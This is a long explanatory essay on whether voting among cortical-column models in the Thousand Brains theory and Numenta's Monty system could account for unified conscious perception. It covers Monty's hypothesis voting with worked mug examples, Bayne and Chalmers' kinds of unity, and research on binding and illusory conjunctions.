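# Voting among cortical-column models and the unity of conscious perception

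## What are column models, and what does it mean for perception to be unified?

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist, developed the Thousand Brains theory with colleagues at the research company Numenta. It describes the neocortex, the folded sheet of tissue, a little over two millimetres thick, that forms the outer part of the mammalian brain. According to the theory, the neocortex holds many complete models of the same object, each in its own cortical column, a vertical unit of tissue less than a millimetre wide. Most other accounts of perception assume that the brain gradually assembles one representation of an object from its features. The human neocortex has roughly 150,000 columns, according to Closer To Truth's *Hawkins’s Thousand-Brain Remembered Modeling*, a summary of Hawkins's work. Not every column learns every object, but Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework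 for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, estimated that a person has hundreds, and probably thousands, of models of each familiar thing.

Someone who looks at a coffee cup while holding it perceives one cup. Yet according to Hawkins and colleagues, some columns model the cup from patches of the retina and others from patches of skin, and no single model combines how the cup looks with how it feels. Their explanation is that the columns vote, exchanging signals until they favour the same object. Whether voting could explain the unity of conscious perception depends on what a column model is and on what "unity" means, since it can refer to several quite different things.

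### The column as a repeated unit

The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered columns in the 1950s in the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how he lowered a fine electrode into the cortex and noted what made each single cell along its path respond. When the electrode went in at right angles to the surface, most cells on the path responded to the same patch of the body and the same kind of stimulus, such as a bent hair or pressure on the skin. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that cells with similar responses stood in vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. The idea met so much scepticism that his co-workers asked to leave their names off the paper.

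Mountcastle later made the much broader proposal that all regions of the neocortex are fundamentally alike, that the column is their repeating unit, and that a region is visual or tactile mainly because of the input it receives. He was more cautious in his late review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), where he wrote that modules may vary between large parts of the brain in their cell types, connections and mode of processing, but are similar in basic design within each part. The Thousand Brains theory builds on the broader proposal and adds an account of what the column does.

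### How one column could learn a whole object

*A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) begins with a thought experiment. A person reaches into a black box and touches an unseen object with one finger. A single touch will rarely identify it, but after a few touches in different places the person recognises a coffee cup. To do this, the brain has to combine what the finger feels with how the finger has moved. From then on, the brain predicts what the finger will feel with each movement. A person using five fingers can often recognise the cup in one grasp.

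The proposal is that the column serving the fingertip does this work by itself. It stores the cup as a set of features at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object, so the rim has the same location in the model however the cup is positioned relative to the body. The column then recognizes objects by elimination. Suppose it has learned a cube and a wedge, and the first touch lands on a feature that both have in the same place. The cells for both objects become active. If the second touch lands on a feature that only the cube has, the cells for the wedge stop firing. In simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, small single-column networks learned hundreds of objects, each with tens of features. The objects could be far larger than the area the column senses at one time, because movement brings their parts under the sensor one after another.

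A column can do this only if it has a way to represent location. The 2019 version of the theory bases this on grid cells, which track where an animal is. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many points in a room, which together form a triangular lattice. A group of cells with the same lattice spacing, called a module, therefore can't identify a unique place on its own, but several modules with different spacings can do so together. If each module distinguishes 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten modules together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion. The active cells change as the animal moves, even in the dark, because the brain updates them using a copy of its motor commands. Hawkins and colleagues propose that every cortical column contains similar cells, which track where the column's patch of skin or retina is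 relative to the object.

*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025), the newest statement of the theory, proposes that cells in layer 6a of the column represent the sensor's location on the object, cells in layer 4 represent the feature at that location, and cells in layer 3 represent the object. Activity in layers 6a and 4 changes with every movement, while activity in layer 3 stays stable as long as the object is the same.

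The same design exists as software. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first working thousand-brains system, in which a "learning module" takes the place of the column. As Goria (2026) summarises it in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, each module keeps a set of hypotheses about which object it is sensing and in what pose, and each hypothesis gains or loses evidence according to how well it predicts the next sensation. Monty recognises objects this way, so the scheme is workable, but this isn't evidence that the neocortex uses it.

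### No top of the hierarchy

In the standard picture, the neocortex is organised as a hierarchy. The first visual region, V1, detects simple features such as edges, and the next region combines them into more complex features. Cells respond to complete objects only after several such steps. Many artificial neural networks for recognising images are organised the same way.

Hawkins and colleagues keep the hierarchical connections but propose a different function for them. They point out that the retina sends signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to V2 and V4 as well as V1, and that about 40% of all possible connections between regions exist, far more than you would expect in a pure hierarchy. On their view, columns at every level learn complete objects, at different scales. Only V1 would recognise the smallest legible print, while both V1 and V2 would recognise larger letters.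 Where possible, each region passes to the next one up an object that is part of a larger object, as a head is part of a dog.

The Thousand Brains theory has no region at the top of a hierarchy that assembles the cup, so if its columns produce a single percept, they must do so through their relations to one another. If there were such a region, it would be the obvious place to look for the one cup that a person perceives, although finding the cup there would not explain why anyone experiences it.

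### The dispute over columns

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the column is a building block of the cortex at all. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, list three problems that have persisted through about seventy years of research:

- Responses change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, but stained tissue shows no borders between one column and the next.
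- Many areas are not columnar. The primary auditory cortex has several maps of sound features, but they are often confined to particular layers.
- Columns vary between species and even between individuals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lacked ocular dominance columns, the bands of cells in V1 that prefer one eye.

They conclude that the concept has failed in its main purpose of identifying one discrete module that performs the same computation everywhere. They suggest that researchers who still want a common building block could look for a "canonical microcircuit", a repeated pattern of connections without fixed edges. *Columnar connectome*, a 2019 review, defends columns as functional units and cites a large literature, much of it on the visual cortex of monkeys. The critics also accept that columns exist there, so the disagreement is over how far the finding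 generalises.

The lack of borders between columns does little harm to the Thousand Brains theory, because Hawkins and colleagues had already called the column "a convenience of nomenclature" in 2019, rather than a physically separate thing. The other two problems are more serious, because the theory depends on small patches of cortex everywhere doing the same kind of modelling.

There is also little direct evidence that columns in early sensory regions model whole objects. Experimenters can decode complex objects from activity in these regions, but they often attribute this to feedback from higher regions. Hawkins and colleagues reply that some cells in V1 and V2 respond according to which object an edge belongs to, and do so too quickly for feedback alone to explain. This is evidence that early regions are sensitive to objects, but it falls well short of showing that their columns store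 models of whole objects. The question about unity is therefore what agreement among columns would explain if they do hold such models.

### Five kinds of unity

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, separate several senses in which a person's experiences can be unified.

Experiences have **object unity** when they seem to be of one thing. A person who looks at a red book experiences the redness and the rectangular shape as belonging to the same book. Explaining how the brain does this is called the binding problem. Two experiences can have the same cause but lack object unity. For example, someone may see a car ahead but, because of an odd echo, hear its engine as coming from behind. The car causes both experiences, but they don't seem to be of one thing.

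**Spatial unity** holds between experiences that place things in a common space. When a person sees a car to the left of a tree, the experiences of the car and the tree have spatial unity but not object unity. A mood such as melancholy seems to have neither kind of unity with any other experience, since it does not present anything as being somewhere.

**Subject unity** holds between experiences that one subject has at the same time. If a walker feels hungry while hearing birdsong, the two experiences have subject unity just because both belong to the walker. This unity follows from the idea of a single subject, so it cannot explain how that subject's experiences are connected to one another.

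The last two kinds rest on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. A state is *access-conscious* if its content is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. The two nearly always occur together in people, but one could know exactly what information a system can report and use without knowing what it is like to be that system, or whether it is like anything.

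Two states, one with the content P and the other with the content Q, have **access unity** when the conjunction "P and Q" is available for report, reasoning and action. For example, a person who sees a book and feels a pain can mention both together, or search the book for a remedy.

**Phenomenal unity** is joint experience. There is something it is like to see the book, something it is like to feel the pain, and something it is like to see the book while feeling the pain, and this last experience includes the other two. The claim that this joint experience exists is substantive, because being in two states at once does not by itself imply an experience of having both.

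A 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling suggests that access unity can fail without phenomenal unity failing. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, then sounded a tone to indicate which row to report. Participants could report about 3.3 of the four letters in whichever row the tone indicated, but only about 4.5 of the twelve when asked for the whole grid. Bayne and Chalmers take this to mean that each row was available but the rows were not available together, because of a bottleneck in report. They grant that participants may instead have had access to the whole grid until the act of reporting destroyed that access. Either way, they see no reason to think that phenomenal unity broke down, since there was presumably something it was like to see the grid as a whole, whether its letters looked sharp or hazy.

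The reverse case, joint access without phenomenal unity, is at least conceivable. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experience. Such a being would have joint access because it could report the book and the pain together, but it would have no experiences to be unified.

It is harder to say whether one subject could have experiences that lack phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that this is impossible, partly because nobody seems able to imagine it, but they are not certain. The philosopher Susan Hurley considered "partial" unity, in which two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. She argued that our failure to imagine partial unity proves little, because there couldn't be anything it is like to have it.

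### Which unity could agreement supply?

The most obvious result of agreement among the columns is consistency, since their models no longer point to different objects. Bayne and Chalmers distinguish this kind of coherence from phenomenal unity, because a person can experience two things together whether or not they fit. They also deny that phenomenal unity, as they define it, requires a single area or mechanism in the brain. On the Thousand Brains theory, then, experience could be unified even though the brain has no centre, but agreement among the columns does not establish that it is.

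Voting does not automatically produce access unity either. Suppose a fingertip column registers that the cup is smooth at one place, and a visual column registers that it is white at another. In the neural theory, the voting connections link the cells that represent the object, but not those that represent the feature or its location. After the vote, both columns favour "cup", but neither represents the cup as both smooth and white. The rest of the brain might still be able to use the two facts together, depending on what else the columns connect to.

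Hawkins and colleagues write that the long-range connections unite the senses into "a singular percept", which could mean one object, one body of usable information or one experience. According to Closer To Truth, Hawkins says voting explains why perception seems single and undistorted, and critics reply that this does not explain what experience feels like.

Suppose many columns, each with its own input and its own model, come to favour compatible hypotheses about what is there. Is that agreement enough to make their features belong to one object, to place several objects in one space, or to make the information jointly available for report and action? Is it enough to make the columns' states the states of one subject, or to give that subject a single experience of it all? Where agreement is not enough, what else is needed?

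## How do the columns reach agreement?

Researchers have worked out column voting in detail twice. The first version, built by Hawkins and colleagues in 2017, is a network of simulated neurons. The second is the algorithm in Monty, which does a similar job with lists of hypotheses and ordinary arithmetic. Columns in the neural network vote only on which objects they may be sensing, while Monty's learning modules also vote on the object's orientation and where on it each sensor may be.

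### Votes that bias but do not drive

Each column in the 2017 model has an input layer and an output layer. The input layer's activity changes with every sensation. Its 2,400 cells are arranged in 150 thin vertical groups, or mini-columns, of 16 cells each. A feature such as a sharp edge selects ten mini-columns, and the signal for the sensor's location on the object selects one cell within each. The ten cells that fire therefore represent that feature at that location. If the same edge appears elsewhere on the object, different cells fire in the same mini-columns.

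The output layer has 4,096 cells, and a set of about 40 of them represents each object. During learning, these cells stay active while the sensor moves over the object, and the connections to them from each new pattern in the input layer grow stronger. Later, any feature of the object at its proper place can activate the set. The sets for different objects hardly overlap, so the layer can represent several possible objects at once without mixing them up.

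Cells in the model receive two kinds of input. Driving input arrives at synapses near the cell body and can make the cell fire. Modulatory input arrives farther out on the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and only brings the cell closer to firing. An output cell gets its driving input from the input layer of its own column. It gets its modulatory input from other output cells, in its own and other columns, that represent the same object. When driving input reaches cells that represent different objects, the cells with the most modulatory input fire and inhibit the others.

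The long-range modulatory connections carry the votes. A vote can help a column choose only among objects that fit its own sensations.

Suppose column 1 has touched a feature that objects A and B share, and column 2 has touched one that B and C share. At first neither column has any basis for choosing, so column 1 activates its cells for A and B, and column 2 activates its cells for B and C. At the next step, the model ranks the cells by their modulatory support, which it measures by counting each cell's active dendritic segments, short stretches of dendrite that each learn to recognise a pattern of activity. If every cell has one segment for each column, a cell for A in column 1 scores 1, because it gets support only from the A cells in its own column. A cell for B scores 2, because it gets support from both columns. The B cells fill all the available places, and the A cells stop firing.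 In column 2, the B cells replace the C cells in the same way. Column 1's cells for C also had support from column 2, but they never fired because they had no driving input.

Both columns now represent B, although neither has touched a feature unique to B. A single column combines successive touches by the same rule, because support left over from one touch biases its response to the next. A second column therefore works like a second touch, but without requiring movement.

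Voting of this kind removes ambiguity, but it cannot settle an outright conflict. If column 1's sensations fit only A and column 2's fit only C, each column has driving input for just one object, and modulatory input cannot change which cells fire, so the columns would keep representing different objects. Hawkins and colleagues did not report simulating this case, but this outcome follows from their activation rule.

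Columns also have to learn how to vote. Each column represents a cup with an arbitrary set of cells, so nothing in the signals themselves shows that two columns' sets stand for the same thing. Connections form between the sets because both are active while the two columns sense the same cup. In the simulations, the researchers reset the output layers whenever they moved on to a new object, so the network did not have to detect the change itself. They suggest that a long enough pause without sensation could reset the layers in the brain.

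### How much faster several columns are

Each simulated object was a list of ten features at ten locations, and the researchers drew the features from a library of between 5 and 30. The objects shared so many features that one sensation by one column could not identify any of them. In one example, a single column needed 11 sensations to settle on the right object, while three columns needed four. The researchers then trained networks with different numbers of columns on 100 objects. As the number of columns rose, the average number of sensations needed fell rapidly and eventually reached one, so a large enough network could identify an object without any movement.

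Three columns that each sense four features take in 12 features between them, about as many as the single column needed. This is only one example, but it suggests that the columns did in parallel what one column does in sequence. Networks with several columns also performed almost as well as an "ideal observer" that made the same number of observations at each step. The ideal observer was a program that remembered every feature it had sensed and where, and picked the object that matched most of them. On these tasks, then, voting combined the columns' observations with little loss of information.

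The researchers counted an object as recognised only when the output layer of every column matched the pattern for that object and for no other. Larger networks still recognised objects sooner, even though more columns had to match.

Extra columns increased memory capacity much less. One column could learn about 400 objects before it began to make mistakes. Adding a second and a third column raised the limit somewhat, because their votes could resolve ambiguities in overloaded columns. The benefit shrank quickly with each added column.

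Hawkins and colleagues identify the output layer with layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, where cells send long connections to other columns. They predict that disabling these connections would make activity there take longer to settle. They also predict that activity should grow sparser as an animal explores a familiar object, because the cells for rejected candidates stop firing. Such experiments would test the theory in a brain, whereas the simulations show only that the mechanism works in a network built to use it.

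### What a hypothesis contains in Monty

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of how well Monty performs. In Monty, a sensor module examines one small patch of a surface and passes on the patch's location, the directions in which it faces and curves, and features such as its colour. The location is in body-centred coordinates, which all the modules share. A learning module stores each object as a cloud of points in the object's own reference frame, with the surface's orientation and features stored at each point.

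When Monty has to recognise something, each learning module keeps a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis has four parts, (m, R, x, e):

- m is the object, such as a mug.
- R is the object's rotation relative to the body.
- x is the place on the object where the sensor is, in the object's reference frame.
- e is the evidence score.

At the start, the module treats every stored point on every known object as a possible location. If the sensor is at a given point, the orientation of the sensed patch limits how the object could be rotated. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*, a page of Monty's documentation, two possible rotations usually remain for each point, because a direction of curvature can run either way along its line. Flat and spherical patches allow more rotations, so the module tries a sample of them. It may track thousands of hypotheses.

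After each movement, the module updates all its hypotheses. If the sensor has moved by v in body coordinates, then under the hypothesis that the object is rotated by R, it has moved by R⁻¹v in the object's frame, where R⁻¹ undoes the rotation. The hypothesised location therefore changes from x to x + R⁻¹v. The module then compares what it senses with what its model has stored near the new location. If nothing is stored there, the hypothesis loses one point. Otherwise, the match in surface orientation changes the score by between −1 and 1, and a match in features such as colour can add up to one more. A colour mismatch never subtracts points, so Monty can recognise a blue mug when it has only learned a red one.

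### How one module's hypothesis becomes another's evidence

Each module turns a hypothesis into a vote by calculating where on the object the other module's sensor would be if the hypothesis were true. It first subtracts its own sensor's location from the other's, in body coordinates, to get the displacement d between them. It then rotates d into the object's frame and adds the result to its own hypothesised location x. The vote is for the location x + R⁻¹d, where R is the rotation from the object's frame to body coordinates. The calculation for movement is the same, except that it uses the displacement of a single sensor as it moves.

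For example, a mug might be 10 centimetres tall with a radius of 4 centimetres. The origin of its reference frame is at the centre of the base, with the third axis pointing up and the handle sticking out along the first. One of the first module's hypotheses places its sensor on the rim at (4, 0, 10). The second sensor is 3 centimetres farther along the first axis and 5 centimetres lower, so d is (3, 0, −5).

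If the hypothesis is that the mug has not been turned, the displacement needs no correction, and the vote points to (7, 0, 5), which is on the handle. If the hypothesis is that the mug has been turned 90° anticlockwise about its vertical axis, undoing that rotation changes the displacement to (0, −3, −5), and the vote points to (4, −3, 5). That point is 5 centimetres from the mug's axis and so 1 centimetre outside the wall, in empty space.

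A third hypothesis also remains possible, which is that the mug has not been turned but the first sensor is at a different point on the rim, roughly (−1.5, 3.7, 10). The vote then points to (1.5, 3.7, 5), which is on the side wall.

| First module's hypothesis | Displacement in the mug's frame | Where the vote points | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rim at (4, 0, 10), no rotation | (3, 0, −5) | (7, 0, 5) | Handle |
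| Rim at (4, 0, 10), turned 90° | (0, −3, −5) | (4, −3, 5) | Empty space |
| Rim at (−1.5, 3.7, 10), no rotation | (3, 0, −5) | (1.5, 3.7, 5) | Side wall |

The second module's own sensations distinguish the handle from the wall. If its sensor is on a thin, sharply curved surface, its hypotheses on the handle already have high scores, and the first module's vote raises them further. The second module votes in return, and applying the reverse displacement of (−3, 0, 5) to (7, 0, 5) gives (4, 0, 10). The first module could not have found that location from one touch of the rim, because a rim feels the same all the way round.

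Before sending its votes, a module scales its evidence scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores run from −4 to 6, for example, a linear scaling turns a score of 4 into 0.6. A module can also leave out weak hypotheses, and with a threshold of 0.8 it would not send this one. For each of its own hypotheses, the receiving module finds the votes that point to nearby places, averages their scores with more weight on the nearest, and adds the result to the hypothesis's score.

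The Thousand Brains Project scales each module's scores so that a module with many observations does not outweigh one with few. Scaling also hides how confident a module is, because its top hypothesis gets a 1 however weak the evidence for it. Some of the uncertainty still reaches the other modules, because a module with many nearly equal hypotheses sends all of them, spreading its votes over many places.

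Repeated voting can count the same observation several times. This follows from the published algorithm, in which modules vote after every observation and their scores already include what earlier votes added. Evidence from module 1 can therefore raise a score in module 2 and then return to module 1 as part of module 2's vote. High scores in both modules may partly reflect this repetition, so the strength of a consensus is not a reliable measure of how much independent evidence supports it.

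### The voting experiment

Leadholm and colleagues tested voting on a standard set of 77 household objects, presented one at a time in a simulator. Monty had learned each object from 14 angles. During the test, they added noise to its input and showed the objects at five new angles. The sensors formed a grid of small patches that moved together, like neighbouring patches of the retina. Each patch had its own learning module, and every module could vote with every other.

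A module in Monty converges when the score of its best hypothesis exceeds every other score by a set margin. Objects with rotational symmetry need a separate rule, because no amount of exploration can show how far a plain bowl has been turned. If all the leading hypotheses are about the same object and have hardly changed for five steps, the module accepts them as equivalent, so agreement can be reached with several rotations still possible.

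The researchers stopped each trial when two modules had converged, however many modules there were. As they added modules, Monty needed significantly fewer steps, and its accuracy stayed roughly the same.

Some of this gain may have come from the stopping rule. Suppose modules do not vote, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of converging within 20 steps. With two modules, the probability that both converge in time is about 6%. With eight, the probability that at least two converge is about 63%. Real modules looking at the same object would not be independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour larger groups. Leadholm and colleagues varied the number of modules, always with voting. To measure voting's contribution, they would need to compare groups of the same size with and without it. The 2017 simulations don't have this problem, because every column had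 to reach the right answer.

Monty can recognise objects without voting. In tests that relied on movement alone, it identified 98.6% of the objects at familiar angles and 88.1% at new angles with noise. Leadholm and colleagues compare recognising objects this way to looking through a straw, which is slow but works.

### No module counts the votes

In *Trying to understand voting process*, a thread on the project's online forum, a newcomer asked why Monty does not send all the votes to one "master" module, since the modules will end up recognising the same object anyway. The contributor rmounir replied that voting exists to bring information into each module. Suppose one module has sensed only the side of a mug, and another has sensed the handle as well. The first can't distinguish the mug from a plain cylinder. A master module could collect both reports and identify the mug, but the first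 module would still be unable to do so. Voting changes the first module's own scores, so it can identify the mug without ever sensing the handle.

Each module therefore arrives at its own result, and consensus means only that the results are compatible. Modules don't need to contribute equally. *Trying to understand voting process* also explains that a module does not vote at a given step if it has received no new sensory input.

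Monty does have one check across modules, the rule that ends a trial. It counts how many modules have reached a match and ends the trial when there are enough. As the Thousand Brains Project describes it, the rule does not compare what the modules matched, and a module that fails to recognise the object can stop early while the others continue. The count doesn't add to any module's evidence. Because it exists to end an experiment, a robot that recognised one object after another would have no obvious use for it.

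Movement is different because two patches of the same retina cannot move in opposite directions, so something has to choose one direction. Each learning module can propose a goal, which is a position and orientation for the sensor to reach. In Leadholm and colleagues' experiments, a module chose its goal by lining up its models of the two most likely objects and finding the point on the more likely one that was farthest from any point on the other. If a mug is the most likely object and a soup can is second, that point is on the mug's handle. With a single sensor that moved over surfaces like a fingertip, these goals raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

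When several modules propose goals, a separate motor system picks the one with the highest confidence, which is the score of the module's best hypothesis divided by the number of observations it has made. A module with a score of 12 after six observations (2 per observation) would win against one with a score of 30 after 20 (1.5 per observation). The losing goals have no influence on that movement. The motor system has no models of its own, and according to the Thousand Brains Project's documentation page *Other Aspects*, it depends on the learning modules for any goal that requires knowledge of objects. Monty thus selects actions centrally, although it has no central place for perception. This does not settle whether the motor system is a bottleneck of the kind that global workspace theory requires.

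### How many connections does voting need?

Connecting every module to every other is practical in a small system. Eight modules that all vote with one another need 56 one-way links. If the human neocortex has 150,000 columns, the same arrangement would need about 22.5 billion links, each made up of many axons.

Hawkins writes in his 2021 book that voting works well even if each column's long-range axons reach only a small, random subset of the other columns. The passage is quoted by markNZed in *Paper referenced in A Thousand Brains*, a thread on Numenta's forum. The claim is plausible because the votes a column receives affect the votes it then sends. If every column reached ten others at random, with little overlap, a signal could in principle spread to 150,000 columns in about six rounds.

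However, real connections are not spread at random over the whole cortex. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the horizontal connections in layers 2 and 3 have a limited reach, so on their account columns in V1 could not agree on a very large printed letter. Neither the 2017 test with growing numbers of columns nor Leadholm and colleagues' experiment measured how well sparse voting works, because both linked every unit to every other.

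### Could neurons exchange locations?

In the neural model, each column checks that its own features are in the right places, but the columns do not check one another's positions because they vote only on the object's identity. If one finger felt a rim and another felt a handle, both columns could settle on "mug" even if the fingers were too far apart to be touching the same mug. In Monty, votes also include position, so each module's vote would place the other finger in empty space.

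The project's own experience suggests that this matters. Viviane Clay, one of Monty's developers, explains in *Trying to understand voting process* that an early version voted only on the object's identity and ignored its pose. It also could not give different hypotheses different amounts of evidence, which made it very brittle when the input was noisy. Another participant in the discussion doubted that any scheme of this kind could work with the noise in real neurons. The 2017 simulations partly answer this doubt, because a single column lost no accuracy when 20% of its active sensory inputs, or 40% of its active location inputs, were changed at random. But that test involved only one column, so it provides little evidence about noise in the votes.

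If the brain votes on locations as Monty does, each column has to represent a place on an object in a form other columns can use. Software can subtract one set of coordinates from another, but it is less clear how neurons would do this for thousands of pairs of columns whose sensors keep moving. Members of the Thousand Brains Project were still discussing this in August 2025. *Review of Reference Frame Transforms in Monty* (2025), the outline of one of their meetings, includes Niels Leadholm's proposal that modules should vote on the object's centroid, the central point of its shape.

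The mug shows how this could work. The first module's unrotated hypothesis puts the centre of the mug 4 centimetres to one side of its sensor and 5 centimetres below. The second module's handle hypothesis puts the centre 7 centimetres to the side of its sensor, at the same height. Since the second sensor is 3 centimetres farther out and 5 centimetres lower than the first, both hypotheses place the centre at the same point. If both modules instead assumed a mug turned by 90°, their estimates of the centre would be more than 4 centimetres apart. Columns that voted this way would compare one shared point and would not need a separate correction for every pair of sensors. The Thousand Brains Project also lists open questions about the proposal, including what happens to voting when the representation of the centroid changes, and whether the timing of neural oscillations could provide a common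 code for location.

Monty's modules therefore reach a kind of agreement for which the neural theory has no settled mechanism yet. An argument about the unity of human perception can't assume that cortical columns agree on everything that Monty's modules agree on.

### Voting across senses and between several objects

The Thousand Brains theory needs votes between vision and touch to explain why someone who sees and holds a cup perceives a single cup. Leadholm and colleagues left these votes to future work. Their algorithm should allow them, because a vote contains only objects, poses and scores, none of which depend on the sense it came from. The Thousand Brains Project's February 2026 documentation says that voting works across senses and gives the same reason, but it reports no experiment. It also assumes that the modules learned their models at the same time and so share a reference frame.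 If a visual module and a touch module had learned the cup separately, Monty would need a further transformation to align their models before their votes could be compared.

Hawkins and colleagues suggested in 2017 that columns with visual input in the neural model could lie among columns with input from the skin and vote with them, but they did not simulate this. The design also includes voting between sensors that move independently, such as a finger on each hand, but this has not yet been demonstrated because the patches in Leadholm and colleagues' experiment moved together.

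Both sets of experiments presented one object at a time, so every voting unit sensed the same thing and agreement was always the right outcome. In ordinary perception, neighbouring columns often sense different objects and should not agree. Hawkins and colleagues thought their network could manage this if each object occupied its own part of the skin or retina. They were less hopeful about objects that were mixed together, as when the index and ring fingers touch one thing while the thumb and middle finger touch another, and suspected that the network would settle on one interpretation or the other. A person holding a key and a coin in one hand, however, can usually feel that there are two things.

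## Does agreement bind features into objects, and objects into a scene?

Someone who holds a key and a coin in one hand has to assign the jagged edge to the key and the round edge to the coin. Matching features to objects is called the binding problem, and it arises constantly in vision. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, explain how. Some neurons in the visual area V4 respond to an object's orientation regardless of its colour, and others respond to its colour regardless of its shape. When only one object is in view, its features can belong to nothing else. When a red vertical bar and a green horizontal bar appear together, the cells for red, green, vertical and horizontal all fire, and the same cells would fire for a green vertical bar and a red horizontal one.

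Position alone can't always show which features belong to the same object, because many cells respond to more than one small spot. Receptive fields, the areas in which a stimulus affects a given cell, get larger along the pathway that recognises objects. In the inferior temporal cortex, they can cover the whole central visual field. The number of possible mistakes also grows quickly with the number of objects. Three coloured letters allow six pairings of colour with shape, and five allow 120.

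### Illusory conjunctions

In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published experiments on what people see when they cannot attend to each object in turn. Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* describes one of them. The researchers flashed a few coloured letters between two black digits for about a fifth of a second. Participants had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. On about a third of the trials they reported an illusory conjunction, pairing the colour of one letter with the shape of another. They reported correct pairings only slightly more often.

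Some of those reports could have been guesses. Treisman and Schmidt checked for this with a search task, which *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes in detail. Participants again reported two digits, then said whether a target such as a red N had been among three coloured letters. Some displays without the target contained both of its features, for example a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others contained a green N but nothing red. Participants wrongly reported the target on 35% of the displays with both features and on 22% of the others. They correctly reported it on 68% of the displays that contained it. Guesses and misread colours should affect both kinds of display without the target, so the gap of 13 percentage points roughly measures how often participants combined the X's red with the N.

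Treisman concluded that the visual system registers colours, orientations and other features in separate maps, each of which connects to a master map of locations. When attention selects a place on the master map, it retrieves all the features there. The brain then has a temporary record of one object's position and properties, which it can compare with stored descriptions. Without attention, a person may know that red and an N are both present but not whether the N is red.

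Other evidence links binding to attention and location. Damage to the parietal lobes, which probably help direct attention, can cause similar errors. Reynolds and Desimone describe a patient, R.M., who had strokes on both sides of the brain and often mixed up the colours of two letters even after looking at them for as long as ten seconds.

Psychologists dispute whether inattention causes the errors in healthy people. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory Conjunctions*, found that conjunction errors outnumbered errors about single features whether or not participants had a demanding second task. *Demystifying visual awareness*, a 2020 critique, attributes the errors to the complexity of the whole task. It notes that the researchers adjusted the display time to make the task moderately difficult, and that swapping colours is an obvious mistake at that level. But the errors do seem to be misperceptions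 rather than guesses. In the experiments of *The eye that binds* (2019), they were more common for the left-hand letter, which participants usually reported first and with more confidence. Guessing should have made them less common for that letter.

Whatever the cause, a person can register every colour and shape correctly and still pair them wrongly. A theory of perception has to explain how the brain usually avoids these errors.

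### How the brain might bind features

In *The Binding Problem*, Treisman (1996) lists three candidate mechanisms for binding: cells tuned to combinations of features, attention to a location, and synchronised firing.

A dedicated cell for red vertical bars would fire only when a bar was both red and vertical. The drawback is that every combination of features would need its own cell. Ten colours, ten shapes and 100 positions already make 10,000 combinations, without counting size or movement.

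With synchronised firing, the cells for red and vertical might fire at the same moment, and the cells for green and horizontal a few milliseconds later. The timing marks which features belong together, so the same cells can take part in different combinations. Other cells still have to detect which cells fire together.

Attention could work by filtering out all objects but one. Reynolds, Desimone and their colleagues recorded from cells in monkeys' visual cortex while two stimuli were inside a cell's receptive field. When the monkey attended elsewhere, the cell's response was a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. When the monkey attended to one of the stimuli, the other had almost no influence, as though the receptive field had shrunk around the attended one. All the active cells then represent the same object, but objects have to be represented one at a time.

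Column models bind features mainly through dedicated cells. In the 2017 neural model, the cells that fire in a column's input layer are specific to one feature at one location on an object. The number of cells needed stays manageable because the model represents each pairing of feature and location with a set of cells. Choosing one cell out of 16 in each of ten mini-columns gives 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, possible location codes for every feature. Monty binds features more simply, because a sensor module sends the colour, orientation and position of a single point in one message.

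In both systems, then, a feature has its place on an object before any vote occurs, so voting does not join the red to the N. Voting could help with the later step of working out that features sensed by different columns belong to the same object.

Column models therefore do not easily explain illusory conjunctions. A column whose patch contained only the green N would represent green and the N's strokes in the right places. Monty's votes contain objects, poses and scores, so they could not transfer a colour from one letter to another. The errors would have to arise in memory or report, or in columns whose patches are large enough to cover several letters. The Thousand Brains theory includes such columns, since V2 works at a coarser scale than V1. But the original problem returns for these columns, which would need attention or some other way to separate the letters.

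### Voting on whole hypotheses

A vote in Monty is for an object in a particular pose. The alternative would be to hold one vote on the object and another on its orientation, and a small example shows why that could go wrong. Suppose three modules sense different parts of one thing, and between them they are considering three possibilities:

| | Mug, upright | Bowl, upright | Mug, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
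| Module 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Module 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Module 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **1** | **0** |

If each module reported only its first choice, modules 1 and 3 would choose "mug", and modules 1 and 2 would choose "upright". Each answer would win two to one, so separate votes would produce an upright mug, even though modules 2 and 3 both give the upright mug their lowest possible score. Adding up the scores for each whole hypothesis puts the upright mug last and the upright bowl first. The bowl wins because one module favours it and the other two have little evidence against it.

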